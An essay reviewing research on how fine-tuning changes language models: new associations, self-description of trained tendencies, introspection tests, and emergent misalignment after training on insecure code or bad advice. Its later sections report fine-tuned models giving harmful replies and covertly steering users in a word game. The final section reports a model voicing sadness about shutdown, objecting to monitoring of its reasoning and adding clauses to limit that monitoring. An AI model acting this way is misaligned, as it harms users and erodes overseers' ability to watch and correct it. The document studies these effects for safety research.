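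### Real and accidental connections

If fine-tuning can only select old knowledge, a model shouldn't be able to extend a connection that nothing in its pretraining suggested. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested this with five models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The training data gave the home city of many fictitious people, but the language of only 20% of them. For example, a model might learn that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. The researchers then tested whether it would predict that Raul speaks French.

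The researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, starting at 0 for the most likely. For real pairs of cities and languages, the correct answer had an average rank between 0 and 0.13 in all five models. The researchers also invented connections, such as one between a person's country and the programming language they used. If everyone in France whose programming language was listed in the training data used Java, the models tended to conclude that Raul, who also lived in France, used Java too.

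The models learned these made-up connections less well. Guessing among all ten answers would give an average rank of 4.5, and guessing among the five of the right type would give 2. Of the 20 results for made-up connections, 17 were better than 2, some only slightly. Qwen 2 7B scored 4.55 on cities paired with the wrong languages, so it had not learned that connection.

Huang and colleagues call the conclusion about Java a hallucination and argue that it comes from the same mechanism as the conclusion about French. "Hallucination" is a little harsh, since a person who had met four people from France who all used Java might also guess that a fifth did. But the result is evidence that fine-tuning can create a connection, because the models already had information about countries and programming languages, while this link between them came from the fine-tuning data.

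It also means a correct answer about Raul's French doesn't show that the model understands why people in Paris tend to speak French. A better test would add that Raul arrived from Japan yesterday and had never lived in France before. A model that understands the connection should then be less sure that he speaks French, while one that only extends a pattern might not change its answer.

The researchers found the same ability in a tiny transformer with one layer and no pretraining. The transformer succeeded when it had two tables of weights, W_O and W_V, but failed when they replaced these with a single table for the product W_O W_Vᵀ. A single table can represent anything the two can, so the difference must come from which solution training finds. With two tables, training favours solutions in which the product has a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be low when the rows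 of a table repeat one another.

A small example shows why this fills gaps. Suppose the rows of a table stand for Alice and Raul, and the columns for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French":

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The training data don't determine x. For a table of this size, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant:

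3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

This is 5 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 when x is 1. Keeping the nuclear norm small therefore gives Raul the same language as Alice. If training instead minimised the sum of the squared entries, it would leave x at 0. The calculation doesn't depend on what the columns mean, so it would work just as well for Java.

### How a model learns to use new facts

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied how larger models use newly learned facts. Suppose a model learns in fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and is then asked what language people in his city speak. One part of the network has to recognise that the question is about John Doe, another has to supply Tokyo, and a later part has to derive Japanese from Tokyo. Learning the fact only requires changing the part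 that supplies Tokyo. Feng and colleagues call the other parts "extractive structures" because they extract the stored fact and work out its consequence.

The model needs the new fact first in this question, but it would need it second if the new fact were that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and the question asked for the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 7B, an open model, on facts of both kinds, while freezing some of its layers so that training couldn't change them. The table gives the average rank of the correct consequence, with 0 as the best score:

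| Layers frozen | New fact needed first | New fact needed second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly unless all its layers were frozen. It could use a fact stored in an early layer as the first step of an inference, and one stored in a late layer as the second. So a model can repeat a fact without being able to use it, and it may draw one kind of consequence but not another. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* used a different method and also found two ways that models retrieve fine-tuned facts. They can add the information while processing a name, or recall it just before producing the answer. In some cases one of these was enough, and in others the model needed both.

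Feng and colleagues think that models learn extractive structures when they are trained on the consequences of facts they have already learned. For example, a model that has stored where someone lives can use that fact to better predict which language the person speaks when it is later trained on text that says so. To test this, they invented a rule that could not have been learned from pretraining text. They paired each city in a set with an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on dax and wug statements for one group of people, then on only the dax statements for new people.

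The models learned all the original statements in whatever order they came. But they predicted the right animals for new people much better if they saw the dax statements before the wug statements, or both mixed together, than if they saw all the wug statements first. Even then, they did slightly better than chance, and the researchers don't know why.

In a further test, they tried to move the rule from one model to another. They trained a model on dax statements, giving weights W_F, then on the matching wug statements, giving weights W_FI. They also trained a second copy on dax statements that assigned different cities to the same people, giving weights W_F′. They then calculated

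W_F′ + (W_FI − W_F).

If the change in brackets contained only a list of people and their animals, the second copy should give each person the animal from the first model. If it contained a way of getting from a city to an animal, the second copy should give the animals that matched its own cities. The average rank of those animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that transferred only the effect of training on the wug statements, the average rank was 8.38. The first model had partly memorised the original animals, but it had also learned a procedure that worked on facts it had not been trained with.

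This is the strongest evidence that further training can create structure. The model had learned about the cities and animals in pretraining, but it learned the procedure for getting from one to the other only in further training. The researchers found similar effects in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, but the results often depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

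### Models with no pretraining

A model trained from scratch on artificial data has no earlier concepts to draw on, so any structure it has must come from that training. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) reports that such models can learn to combine facts without written steps, but do so reliably only if training continues long after they have memorised the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Even then, the models could not combine facts systematically, although they learned to compare things systematically.

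In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied the process in more detail by training GPT-2-style models on made-up facts with the same two-step form as "Russ's spouse was born in Showing". The models first memorised their training data. Next they learned to answer new questions that combined facts they had already used in other two-step questions. Finally, they learned to answer questions whose first step required a fact they had only seen on its own, but they never learned to do this when the second step required such a fact.

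The researchers then removed some facts from the second step of all the training questions. The models failed on every test question that needed one of those facts as the second step, even though they had seen the facts stated alone and had used them as first steps.

This may explain why Balesni, Korbak and Evans's models couldn't combine two invented facts while Feng and colleagues' models could learn the rule about animals. Balesni and colleagues used a given spouse's birthplace as a second step only in the test questions. In the animal experiment, the models had been trained to go from Tokyo to the tiger for other people before being tested on someone new. The familiar facts that Llama 3 8B could combine with new ones had probably been second steps in pretraining too.

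Ye and colleagues also looked for the intermediate answer inside the model. When the models had only memorised their data, the researchers could already read the intermediate answer from the activations 92% of the time for facts used in two-step questions, but the models couldn't yet use it to answer new questions. To test whether a model was using the intermediate answer, the researchers copied the activations for that answer from one question into another and checked whether the final answer changed to match. It almost never did in the memorisation stage, but it did once the model could answer new questions. By then, the activations for the same intermediate answer had also become similar across different questions, which is the kind of shared state that Gareth Evans's account of tacit knowledge requires.

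Creating such structure takes a lot of data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of reasoning steps. Treutlein and colleagues supplied a few thousand documents for each city. These are very unlikely to have taught GPT-3.5 to combine facts, so that ability probably came from pretraining.

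### What pretraining has to leave in place

Fine-tuning can't make use of everything a model has memorised, however. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes models that learned invented biographies in pretraining and were then fine-tuned on questions and answers about half of the people. The models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, but if each biography had appeared in only one wording, they answered almost no questions about the other half correctly. Varying the wording in pretraining largely solved the problem. The paper's explanation is that the models had stored the facts in a disorganised way that later training couldn't use.

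*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves, for a very simple model, that fine-tuning on some of the facts learned in pretraining makes the others accessible too, provided it covers enough of the ways pretraining encoded them. If it covers too few, the remaining facts stay in the weights but the model can't use them in its answers.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested a related idea on 70 real relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. For instance, in the relation between places and continents, they replaced each continent with an arbitrary animal, so that Paris went with the crab and Tokyo with the zebra. They fine-tuned a model on some of the places without explaining the rule, then tested whether it gave Munich, also in Europe, the crab. Every model learned its training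 examples perfectly, but performance on new examples varied greatly between relations.

The best predictor of success on new examples was how accurately a linear probe could read the original relation from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across the 70 relations, probe accuracy correlated with success at 0.87 to 0.92 in every model. The correlation with how well the model could state the original facts was lower, at 0.63 to 0.74. The fine-tuned models' wrong answers also matched one of the probe's top three predictions more often than chance.

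In this experiment, fine-tuning created the link between Europe and the crab, but the model could extend it to Munich only because pretraining had already grouped Munich with Paris. Something similar probably happened with the made-up connections and the animals assigned to cities. Mehri and Schütze's evidence is a correlation, though, and relations that a probe can read easily may be easier to learn for some other reason. To rule that out, researchers would have to change how readable a relation is in a pretrained model and see whether the model's success on new examples of that relation changes too.

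## Models that describe behaviour they were trained into

Fine-tuning can teach a model tendencies as well as facts. Stich thought that people can normally report their beliefs, so one can ask whether a model can report a tendency that no training document described.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices between a gamble and a safer option, such as a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller, certain one. The correct choice was always the gamble, but the training data never used the word "risk" or labelled the gamble as the risky option. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of such a model answering "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries.

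Betley and colleagues used the same design for two other behaviours. They trained a model to write code with security flaws, and it later described its code as insecure. They also trained a model to play Make Me Say, a game in which it must get a user to say a particular word without using the word or revealing that there is a game. They then asked the model which word it was trying to elicit.

Researchers call a model's ability to describe behaviour it was trained into "behavioural self-awareness". "Behavioural self-description" is a safer name, because it doesn't assume that the model is aware of anything. The tasks are inductive, like the one with City 50337, because each training example shows one choice and the latent fact is the tendency behind all of them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that the model can't have read the answer in its training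 data. They suggest that the model may have some access to its own tendency, or that training it to take risks may also have trained it to call itself risk-seeking.

### One direction is enough

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* repeated the three tasks on open models to find the smallest change that produces accurate self-descriptions. The researchers used a LoRA adapter with r = 1 on a single layer. An adapter of this size can only add multiples of one fixed list of numbers to the layer's output. They compared it with much larger adapters on every layer, and with steering vectors that they either extracted from the small adapter or trained from scratch. The table gives the share of answers that described the trained behaviour:

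| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Make Me Say, "ring" | Make Me Say, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on all layers, r = 32 | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Adapter on one layer, r = 1 | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the small adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained from scratch | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The small adapter did about as well as the large ones except in the word game, although its scores come from whichever layer worked best for each task. Many of the questions were easy to answer by association. For example, the researchers asked the model to say in one word whether it wrote secure or insecure code, or to pick the target from a list of ten words. Asking for a film title that contained the target word was more demanding.

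They also trained one model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, on both risky choices and insecure code and compared the resulting vectors. The cosine similarities were between −0.27 and 0.19. This is only weak evidence that the tasks use different representations, because Wang, Engels and colleagues found low similarity even between vectors trained on the same function. Swapping the vectors was a better test. The risk vectors produced the right self-description on only 18% to 22% of the questions about code, and the code vectors did so on 10% or 11% of the questions about risk.

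The paper concludes that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts instead of developing a unified self-awareness. The results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general readiness to describe oneself. They are less informative about whether the model already had a general ability to inspect itself. If it did, each vector would encode the trait to be inspected, such as a preference for risk, and the ability would lie in the weights that fine-tuning left unchanged, so we would expect the vectors to differ.

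### Three ways to reach the same answer

A model trained to gamble might call itself risk-seeking because it inspects itself, meaning that some process in the network detects the tendency and the model's answer depends on the result.

Researchers disagree about what should count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Comsa and Shanahan, defines it without requiring a model to have direct access to its internal states. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that this leaves out what makes introspection useful. It proposes that a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider with no special knowledge could use with the same resources, so a correct self-description isn't enough.

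The model might instead infer during training that the assistant it plays is a gambler, much as it might infer that City 50337 is Paris, and then answer as a gambler would. Its description would then come from a learned fact about a character, and the model wouldn't have to examine itself to give it.

A simpler explanation is that training shifts the model towards the concept of risk whenever it answers. This shift makes both risky options and the word "risk" more likely, but neither effect depends on the other, and the model needs no representation of itself.

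These explanations make different predictions. A simple shift towards risk should make the gambling model describe other AI systems as risk-seeking too, whereas self-inspection should affect only what it says about itself. Character inference predicts that the model will also claim traits that go with gambling, such as a dislike of insurance, even if it still chooses insurance when offered it. Self-inspection predicts that the model's description will match what it does, and will change if we change its behaviour without giving it new information about its character.

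The best evidence for a shift comes from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, which found that one steering vector could replace the adapter for both the choices and the self-description on the risk task. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites the same result as a sign of an introspective mechanism, and holds that the original finding requires the model to have privileged access to its internals. This doesn't follow, because a vector that makes words such as "cautious" more likely can produce the right description without the model detecting anything.

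A shift and self-inspection could also both be present, because the model might detect the shift. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports part of this. The researchers added a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At one strength, Gemma 3 27B answered yes in about 11% of trials with an injection and in none without. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised these figures to 64% and 7%. Tests on the network's parts suggested that the model detects an injection in one set of layers and identifies the concept mostly in later ones. To detect an injection, the model has to respond to whether its internal state is unusual, which is a form of inspection.

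However, an injected vector for bread is a momentary disturbance, and noticing it is different from knowing how one tends to make choices. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that models could detect that something was odd without reliably identifying what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. A mechanism like this might let the gambling model detect that something about it had changed, but would be unlikely to produce the word "risk-seeking".

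A shift supports the argument about implicit commitment better than it supports self-knowledge. If one added vector changes both what a model chooses and how it describes its choices, a single state affects two kinds of task, as Gareth Evans's account of tacit knowledge requires. The state might still be too crude to count as a commitment to the claim that the model prefers risk, since it could equally lead the model to say that everyone prefers risk.

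### Reporting numerical preferences

A description such as "risk-seeking" takes one word, and a model might get it right through a loose association. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report exact preferences. They invented 100 shoppers and other decision-makers, each named after a character. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor chose between refrigerators. Each option had five attributes. The character chose whichever option o had the higher score

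ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅,

where oᵢ is the option's standardised value on attribute i and ωᵢ is the weight the character gives it. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each character and never showed them the weights.

They then had the models make new choices as each character and used these choices to estimate the weights the models were applying. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a decision and report the weights without stating a choice, so the models couldn't work them out from choices in the context window. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For the original models, which had not learned these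 preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

A single constant shift can't explain the result either, because the models had to learn 500 different weights. Training could have given each character its own shift, but it is hard to see how pushing a model towards the concept of ceilings would also make it report a weight close to −60. Character inference explains the result more naturally. Researchers prompted the model to imagine that it was Macbeth, so it could have learned during training that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and used that fact both to choose and to report. Researchers could check this by asking the model about Macbeth's tastes without asking it to play him. If it did just as well, its reports would show knowledge of a character rather than of its own processing.

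Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect, but they did show that training improves the models' reports. After the models trained on correct reports for half of the characters, their reports for the other half had a correlation of about 0.75 with the weights the models were using. The highest correlation the researchers found for people was about 0.80.

The same practice improved reports about characters that had never appeared in training. For these characters, the models relied on their own ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is harder to interpret because these preferences weren't random. General knowledge about people could have guided both the choices and the reports, and the practice may have taught the models to express that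 knowledge as numbers on the right scale.

### Self-ratings after harmful training

If a model's self-description reflects its current state, it should change back when the model's behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 samples of insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model harmful well beyond trivia and code. They then fine-tuned the same copies on correct answers or secure code.

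At each stage, the researchers measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts. They took ten replies to each and counted only the worst. They also asked the models to rate themselves by choosing between words, placing themselves on a scale, giving a number, or answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. All the scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives averages over the three sizes:

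| Stage of training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the models scored about 0.07. Self-ratings rose and fell with behaviour (rank correlation 0.79 across 15 versions of the models). That correlation mostly reflects the large differences between stages, so it doesn't show that self-ratings track differences in harmfulness between models at the same stage.

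After retraining on correct answers, the self-ratings fell much more than the behaviour improved. The largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, so the two smaller ones must still have averaged about 0.55, although their self-ratings had dropped. Self-ratings based on accurate introspection should have reflected the harmfulness that remained. The scoring method may explain part of the gap, because a model that gives one harmful reply in ten to a prompt gets a high score for that prompt but might reasonably describe itself as mostly harmless.

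Another problem is that the trivia models had learned to answer questions wrongly, and a model that gives the wrong answer when asked whether it is good or evil will call itself evil. Training on correct answers would then reverse the self-rating even if the model knew nothing about itself. This objection applies less to the models trained on insecure code, and their self-ratings changed less. Researchers could ask the trivia models to rate a plainly harmless assistant to separate a habit of wrong answers from self-description.

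Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that developers could ask models about their own safety as well as testing their behaviour. They acknowledge that a model's description of itself as harmful may be just another trained behaviour, learned without any introspection, and that a deceptive model might misreport what it could detect.

### Predicting ordinary behaviour

All of these studies deliberately gave models a new tendency. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar tested how well models can predict the tendencies they already have. They used nine tests of behaviour and twelve model configurations from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Some models were included twice, at different reasoning settings.

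One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The researchers measured this rate separately for questions on different academic subjects, then asked the model to predict its rate for each subject. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and tests. It shows whether a model knows where it is more likely to give in. The researchers also asked each model the same questions about capable AI agents in general:

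| Information given | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

When the models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Giving them the exact questions helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked just as well (+0.24 and +0.28, a difference within the margin of error). The average of the other models' predictions about themselves was an even better guide to a model's behaviour, at +0.35. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25.

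Giving a model its own past results raised its score to +0.19, but a separate model given the same results scored +0.28. The improvement came from information in those results, which the separate model could use at least as well. Under the strict definition of introspection, these models therefore weren't introspecting.

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because then there would be nothing specific to know. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of each model's behaviour that was its own as

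1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between its behaviour and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The share was about 0.04 on a test of general knowledge, where models mostly found the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 on tests in which models acted as airline agents under pressure to break company policy. In those tests, there was plenty to know that the models failed to report. The models saw only the start of each interaction, though, so they also had to forecast how a long conversation would develop.

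When asked about "you", the models consistently made more favourable predictions than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, their predictions about themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact questions. On the general knowledge test, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation.

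The wording of the questions may explain some of the low predictions. In a check on six models, 72% of the answers to questions about "you" were exactly zero. A model asked how often it would give in to a user seems to answer that it would not, which is closer to stating a policy than making a forecast. But when the researchers described the situation in the third person and changed only whether the final question was about the model or a typical AI assistant, the two questions predicted behaviour equally well.

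The newest models didn't clearly do better. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, their predictions from a description were better by 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement with scale is still possible.

### Training models to know themselves

Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own tendency to say yes. The models became better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed it, by an average of 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 in a Gemma model. Llama had therefore partly learned to describe how it behaved before the fine-tuning. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other tests.

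Models can learn to predict their reply to a particular prompt much more easily than they can learn to predict their tendencies from a description. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues, reported that models trained to predict properties of their own replies predicted them better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions adjusted when their behaviour changed. When Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training on Llama, its accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 46% to 74%, but its score for predicting its tendencies from a description barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

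A model could predict a single reply by working it out internally and reporting one feature of it, which is a different ability from predicting how often it behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations. This distinction may help explain why *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies without special training, but that their performance doesn't readily transfer between tasks.

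### Do the findings conflict?

The studies of new tendencies and *Strangers to Themselves* mostly measure different things. A correlation across subjects ignores a model's overall level. A model that gave up its correct answers 60% of the time on average and predicted 60% for every subject would score zero, even though it had described itself quite well. The gambling model only had to report an overall level, not which gambles it was most likely to take. However, the low predictions about harmful behaviour suggest that ordinary self-descriptions also get the overall level wrong, so the difference in measures doesn't fully explain the difference in results.

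New and ordinary tendencies may also differ inside the model. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that no single forward pass represents a general rate of behaviour, because the rate emerges from how the whole network responds to many situations. If they are right, fine-tuning on gambles could create an exception, since it can add the same vector every time the model answers. The tendency would then be present in the forward pass that produces the self-description, so the description could reflect it.

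But models can't always easily report a tendency they were recently trained into. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models in hundreds of behaviours, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or making mistakes only when correcting spelling. When asked open questions about unusual behaviour, Qwen3 models of three sizes described the trained behaviour less than 10% of the time. Many of these behaviours were narrower than a taste for risk, and an open question gives a model less help than a choice between "secure" and "insecure".

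The researchers then trained one LoRA adapter across many of these models to make each describe its own behaviour. On models the adapter had not been trained with, the success rate rose to 38% for the smallest size and 77% for the largest. The weights therefore contained usable information about the trained behaviours that the models hadn't reported without the adapter. This doesn't show that the models were already inspecting themselves, because the adapter may have added the connection between the behaviour and a description of it.

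Shenoy and colleagues also compared new behaviours with older ones. The model described a behaviour 22% to 26% of the time when they introduced it after training the adapter, and 8% to 10% of the time when it was already in the model on which they trained the adapter. They tested only two behaviours this way, but the difference is what we would expect if a recent change is easier to report than a settled tendency.

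Plunkett and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that self-descriptions are always generic. The weights were random and the original models could not guess them, so the reports contained specific information from fine-tuning, whether about the model or the character it was playing.

Researchers could test the explanations more directly by combining the methods. They could train a model to take risks with money but avoid them with health, then ask it to predict its own choices in each area and those of AI agents in general. If it predicted the same pattern for itself and for AI agents in general, a shift in its concepts would be the most likely explanation. If it predicted the pattern only for itself, it would have learned something about itself or its character. The researchers could then change its behaviour and check whether its description changed too.

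## Narrow training that changes wider opinions and preferences

Fine-tuning a model on gambles changes what it says about risk, which is the subject of that training data. Some narrow training also changes a model's answers on subjects its training data don't cover. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained models to give outdated, nineteenth-century names for birds, and the models then answered other questions as if living in that century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues call this result a "19th-century persona" in one sentence and write of "beliefs" about the century in another.

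Those descriptions mean different things. If the model has acquired a view of the world, it treats the statement that it is the nineteenth century as true and relies on it whenever the date matters. If it is playing a character, it writes as a person of that time would, but what it treats as true hasn't changed, just as a novelist can write a Victorian doctor's letters while still knowing about antibiotics. Training may instead have only moved the model along a broad statistical association. Old bird names occur in old books alongside steamships and telegrams, so training on the names could make the model more likely to mention all of these without representing any date or person.

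The model would be implicitly committed to the claim about the date only if it had learned a view of the world. If it had learned a character instead, it could still have other commitments, as in the Pangolin case.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Researchers have studied this kind of spread most closely in models trained on bad computer code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original study, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general prompts, which researchers usually call emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model made for programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational.

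Harmful answers often remain a minority. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied three open models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They classified 6% to 13% of answers to 24 open-ended questions as misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. Two of these models had only 8 and 14 billion weights. This seems to conflict with *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which tested 12 models and found the effect consistently above 200 billion weights but not below 70 billion. The results may differ because of the studies' training data or scoring.

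The control with educational code better supports the idea that the model inferred a character than the idea that it learned a simple association with bad code. The flawed code is the same in both datasets, but it is malicious to slip it to an unsuspecting user and not to write it for a security course. A model that had inferred what sort of assistant would write the training answers should react to that difference. The control isn't decisive, because the requests also differ in wording, and a model could associate requests for teaching material with harmless text.

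The models' internals also provide evidence that characters are involved. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that researchers can use to raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect depends on a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without fine-tuning raised its rate as high as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

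This is good evidence that pretraining supplied the material and that a shared internal state causes many of the harmful answers. But Wright's objection applies too, because the state might represent a villain or only the kind of text in which villains appear.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread depends on similarity to the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that data inside the model before fine-tuning, using

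distance = 1 − cos(h, μ),

where h is the model's activations for the test prompt and μ is the average of its activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relation is probably looser for single prompts. The form of the training data mattered too. Harmful answers were about half as common when the same material came as code instead of as requests for advice.

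Li and colleagues also told some models to act evil. These models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned ones, but how harmful the answers were had no consistent relation to distance (an average correlation of −0.08, against −0.75 after fine-tuning). The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. Their result is evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but it would also fit a narrower one. An instruction to be evil precedes every question, whereas a character learned from one kind of request might appear mainly in similar requests.

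There may also be more than one such character. In one model, Li and colleagues found that the direction linked to misalignment after training on bad medical advice was almost at right angles to the one linked to it after training on insecure code. Removing the code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

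In a further test, Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions and averaged the harmfulness scores of 30 replies to each version. In the four models they examined, the scores for versions of the same question spanned more than 50 points out of 100 on average. Such additions wouldn't usually change a person's values, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that the models have a settled outlook.

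### Sports teams and politics

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (January 2026), Owen Terry fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B on short exchanges in which the user asks for the model's favourite sports team and the model names one. One copy was trained on 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and another on 98 naming teams from coastal states. Based on a political association that many Americans would recognise, Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

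He registered nine questions in advance, on subjects such as gay marriage, abortion and the two main parties, and asked each model for a rating from 0 to 9. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their answers more widely and sometimes moved several points, but mostly in the same direction as each other. Both supported the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, more than the original did, and both also supported abortion, usually a liberal one. Neither leaned clearly to one side overall.

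Terry then took some of the most unusual ratings, presented each to the model as its own answer, and collected 50 explanations. If the model had a connected outlook, its reasons should have fitted the ratings. When explaining a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the number, sometimes wrote "My response should have been a 9", and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal model was even less coherent. The original model nearly always justified its ratings, usually after saying it had no personal opinions.

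Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since every training example gave a blunt answer to a question about taste. Terry also suggests that fine-tuning may have made the models less coherent and their ratings noisier. Training another copy on favourite colours or soups would help distinguish these explanations from an effect specific to sport. The two lists of teams may also have overlapped, because several Southern states have a coast.

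Even if the experiment had gone as Terry expected, it would have been poor evidence of commitment, because liking Clemson football doesn't imply any view on abortion. Asking whether the model wanted Clemson to beat its rivals would have tested whether it had taken on the preference at all, since liking a team implies wanting it to win.

### Models that claim to be conscious

Claiming to be conscious has clearer consequences than a taste in football. In *Consciousness Cluster*, James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples in which it said it was conscious and had feelings but was still an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that did not appear in the training data.

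The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also objected to people monitoring its written reasoning, wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, and said it deserved moral consideration. Its view of being tested with hostile prompts and its interest in having a physical body did not clearly change. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions but less strongly.

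The changes also affected what GPT-4.1 did. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, it sometimes openly added clauses to limit the monitoring. The researchers never saw it sabotage a task. These additions are better evidence than stated opinions, although the invitation came close to asking for the model's opinion.

The researchers compared this model with controls, including one trained to say it was a toaster and one trained to deny being conscious. The second control gave short answers in the same format, so brevity alone can't explain the shift. In a comment on the study, Chua agreed that more evidence would help rule out an effect from training a model on answers it would not have written itself. He also stressed that the training answers must not mention feelings about shutdown, because that would teach the model the preference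 the experiment was meant to detect.

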